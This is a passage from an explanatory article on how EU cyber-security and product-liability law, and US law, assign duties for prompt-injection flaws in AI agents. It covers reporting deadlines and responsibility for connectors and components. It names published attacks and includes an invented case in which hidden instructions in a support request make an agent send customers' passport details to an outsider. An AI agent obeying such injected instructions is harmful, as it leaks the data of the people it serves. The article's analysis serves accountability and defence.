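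This boundary excludes some of the agents in the published attacks. Large cloud services outside the Act may still have duties under NIS 2, a separate EU directive on network security.

### Whether an injection path is a vulnerability

The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. "Susceptibility" fairly describes a model's tendency to follow instructions in strangers' text. The definition applies even if no fix exists, and it makes no exception for behaviour that a vendor calls expected or places outside its threat model. Thacker's distinction between injection and the real vulnerability helps in finding a fix, but a manufacturer could not safely rely on it to avoid these duties.

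From December 2027, the Act will require products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, meaning those that an adversary could use effectively in practice. If "vulnerability" is defined broadly, a strict reading of this requirement could bar every agent that both reads and sends email from the market, because no vendor can train a model to never follow an injected instruction.

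The guidance supports a less drastic reading. According to Orrick, the guidance accepts some remaining risk if the manufacturer has reduced it to an appropriate level. Cost and commercial strategy don't determine what is appropriate. If the available measures are not enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. On this reading, a manufacturer could sell an agent whose model sometimes follows injected text, but would have to limit what the agent can then do. This reading is more workable, but it is unclear how much authorities will require manufacturers to limit their agents.

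Flaws that arise only when tools are combined are another difficult case, because the maker of a connector can argue that its own product has no weakness. But the maker's risk assessment must cover reasonably foreseeable use, including likely interactions with other systems. MCP servers are made to be connected to agents, which commonly have several tools, so a maker would struggle to argue that the combination was unforeseeable.

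A warning in the documentation may not be enough either. In SCHUTZWERK's example, a manual that tells customers to use a product only on trusted networks can't replace a login on the product's controls. A protected environment can still be part of the intended purpose if it is real and documented. Anthropic's advice to use Claude Code Security Review only on trusted pull requests raises the same issue. The advice would count for more if the product refused outsiders' pull requests by default.

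### What a manufacturer must report

The reporting duty covers actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the product's security. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. An incident can be severe if, for example, it undermines the product's ability to keep sensitive data confidential. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the deadlines.

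| Stage | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available | Within one month of the 72-hour notification |

The manufacturer files each notification once, through a platform that ENISA runs, and both ENISA and a national incident response team receive it. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and tell them how they can protect themselves. If the manufacturer is slow to do so, the national team may inform them instead.

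A researcher's demonstration does not trigger the duty. According to SCHUTZWERK, Germany's cybersecurity agency explained in September that a published exploit is not evidence of active exploitation. EchoLeak probably would not have triggered the duty, since Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. Likewise, the Act would not have required vendors to tell users about Comment and Control unless somebody had used it maliciously.

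The reporting period starts when an initial assessment makes the manufacturer reasonably certain that it has something to report. The manufacturer has to assess suspicious signs without delay, but an agent compromised by prompt injection can leave few of them. In an attack like ShadowLeak, only the manufacturer's logs could show the theft, so a manufacturer that keeps poor logs may never learn that it has anything to report.

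The final deadline is also weak because a measure that only mitigates the vulnerability starts the 14 days, so a manufacturer could submit its final report after blocking one payload. The report must describe the vulnerability and the corrective measures, but the Act's list of required contents does not include what an attacker could still do.

These duties already apply to older products and continue after the manufacturer stops supporting them. Very small and small companies face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they still have to report.

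### Updates, components and open-source maintainers

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of newly marketed products must also handle vulnerabilities effectively throughout a support period of at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. A vendor of a fast-changing agent might argue for a shorter period, but it would have to justify this by how long people are likely to use the product.

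A manufacturer is allowed to fix only the latest version of its software if users can move to that version for free and don't have to pay for new hardware or a different environment. Under the guidance, ordinary testing and configuration don't count as extra costs.

Under the Act, a substantial modification can require a new assessment of the product. A security update normally isn't a substantial modification, even if it changes functions, as long as its only purpose is to reduce risk. This exception would normally cover a broad repair such as Anthropic's removal of the shell from its GitHub Action. Adding a connector could count as a substantial modification, because a new source of input may increase the risk.

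The Act assigns responsibility for flaws in third-party components more clearly than the vendors did in the dispute over how MCP starts local servers. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever maintains it, repair the problem in its own product without waiting for the maintainer, and share any code it wrote for the fix. Before adding a component, the manufacturer must also exercise due diligence, which can include checking vulnerability databases and the component's update history. Such a check might have alerted Anomaly to the outdated package behind OpenCode's sign-in flaw.

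Open-source maintainers have lighter duties or none, depending on who controls the releases and how they make money:

- Someone who contributes code without controlling releases has no duties under the Act.
- An individual who publishes free software without monetising it is outside the Act.
- A foundation or company that gives sustained support to software meant for commercial use may be an open-source steward. It needs a security policy, must cooperate with authorities and has limited reporting duties, but it can't be fined.
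- A company that uses free software to make money from another service can be a full manufacturer.

GitHub's and Supabase's MCP servers may belong in the last group, because they are free but connect to services the companies sell. The Agentic AI Foundation looks more like a steward of MCP itself. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes stewards as reporting "once applicable", which suggests their duty starts later than the manufacturers'.

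### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Authorities can fine a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, but an injured person has to seek compensation under a different law. The Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. The Cyber Resilience Act's preamble confirms that a manufacturer may be liable when a lack of security updates causes damage.

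The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product. The injured person may then claim the full amount from either, and the companies have to divide it between themselves. A manufacturer can sometimes escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when it released the product. That defence looks weak for prompt injection, which researchers have described publicly since 2022. The lack of a complete fix doesn't establish the defence, which depends on whether the defect could have been discovered.

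The directive has a large gap in its coverage of the attacks that researchers report most often. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work, but not for a breach of privacy or a purely financial loss alone. A person may therefore have a claim if an injected instruction deletes their family photographs, but if it copies their emails to a stranger, they will usually have to rely on data protection law, which allows compensation for both financial and non-financial harm.

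Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A claimant therefore has to check whether their country has done so and how its courts handle such claims.

### The United States

In the United States, responsibility depends more on contract terms, negligence and consumer protection law. A contract between a vendor and a business customer can cap damages or make the customer responsible for what an agent does. Large customers can negotiate these terms, while consumers generally accept the standard ones.

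To win a negligence claim, an injured person has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A published attack makes it harder for the company to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, and a competitor's path fix may show that a repair was practical. But courts in many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. Consumer protection law can apply when a company misleads people about security. A vendor that blocks only one wording of an attack and then announces that it has fixed the vulnerability risks liability under that law and puts its users' data at risk.

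### An invented case

Suppose that in February 2028 a Spanish travel agency uses a desktop agent to answer support requests. The platform vendor develops the agent and its hosted model. A separate tool maker sells a help-desk connector, which the agency installs on the same computer. Both products first went on sale in January 2028. A criminal files a request containing hidden instructions, and the agent follows them, using the connector to send customers' passport details to an outside address. Both products have worked as documented.

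| Question | Likely answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Are the vendor and the tool maker manufacturers? | Yes, each sells an installed product under its own name | Settled |
| Is the hosted model part of the vendor's product? | Yes, the program needs it and the vendor developed it | Settled |
| Is the travel agency a manufacturer? | No, it only uses the products | Settled |
| Whose product contains the vulnerability? | Perhaps both | Open |
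| How far must each manufacturer restrict its product? | Enough to reduce the risk to an appropriate level | Open |
| Must the agency notify the data protection authority? | Yes, normally within 72 hours of learning of the theft | Settled |
| Can travellers use the Product Liability Directive? | Not for the leak alone | Settled |
| Who finally bears the agency's costs? | It depends on the contracts and national law | Open |

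A dispute over whose product is at fault is not a good reason to delay reporting. The vendor could blame the connector for accepting any recipient, and the tool maker could blame the agent for following a stranger's instructions. But even a manufacturer that denies having a vulnerability may have to report a severe incident, because its product failed to protect confidential data. Both companies lose little by reporting, since the Act provides that notifying the authorities does not in itself increase liability.

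The travel agency can also report the attack to a national response team. If the attack exploited a vulnerability, the team must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. This gives a deployer another way to reach a manufacturer that ignores its emails, although it doesn't guarantee a fix.

The travellers would probably claim against the agency first, under data protection law. The agency might then try to recover its costs from the two manufacturers, but it could not claim under the Product Liability Directive as an injured party, because only individuals can claim for their own damage under it.

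If the agency had used the agent only through a browser, and the vendor offered no installed version, the vendor would probably have no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, but the tool maker would still have duties. If the theft had happened in early December 2026, with both products already on sale, the two manufacturers would have had to report it, but the Act would not yet have required them to repair anything.
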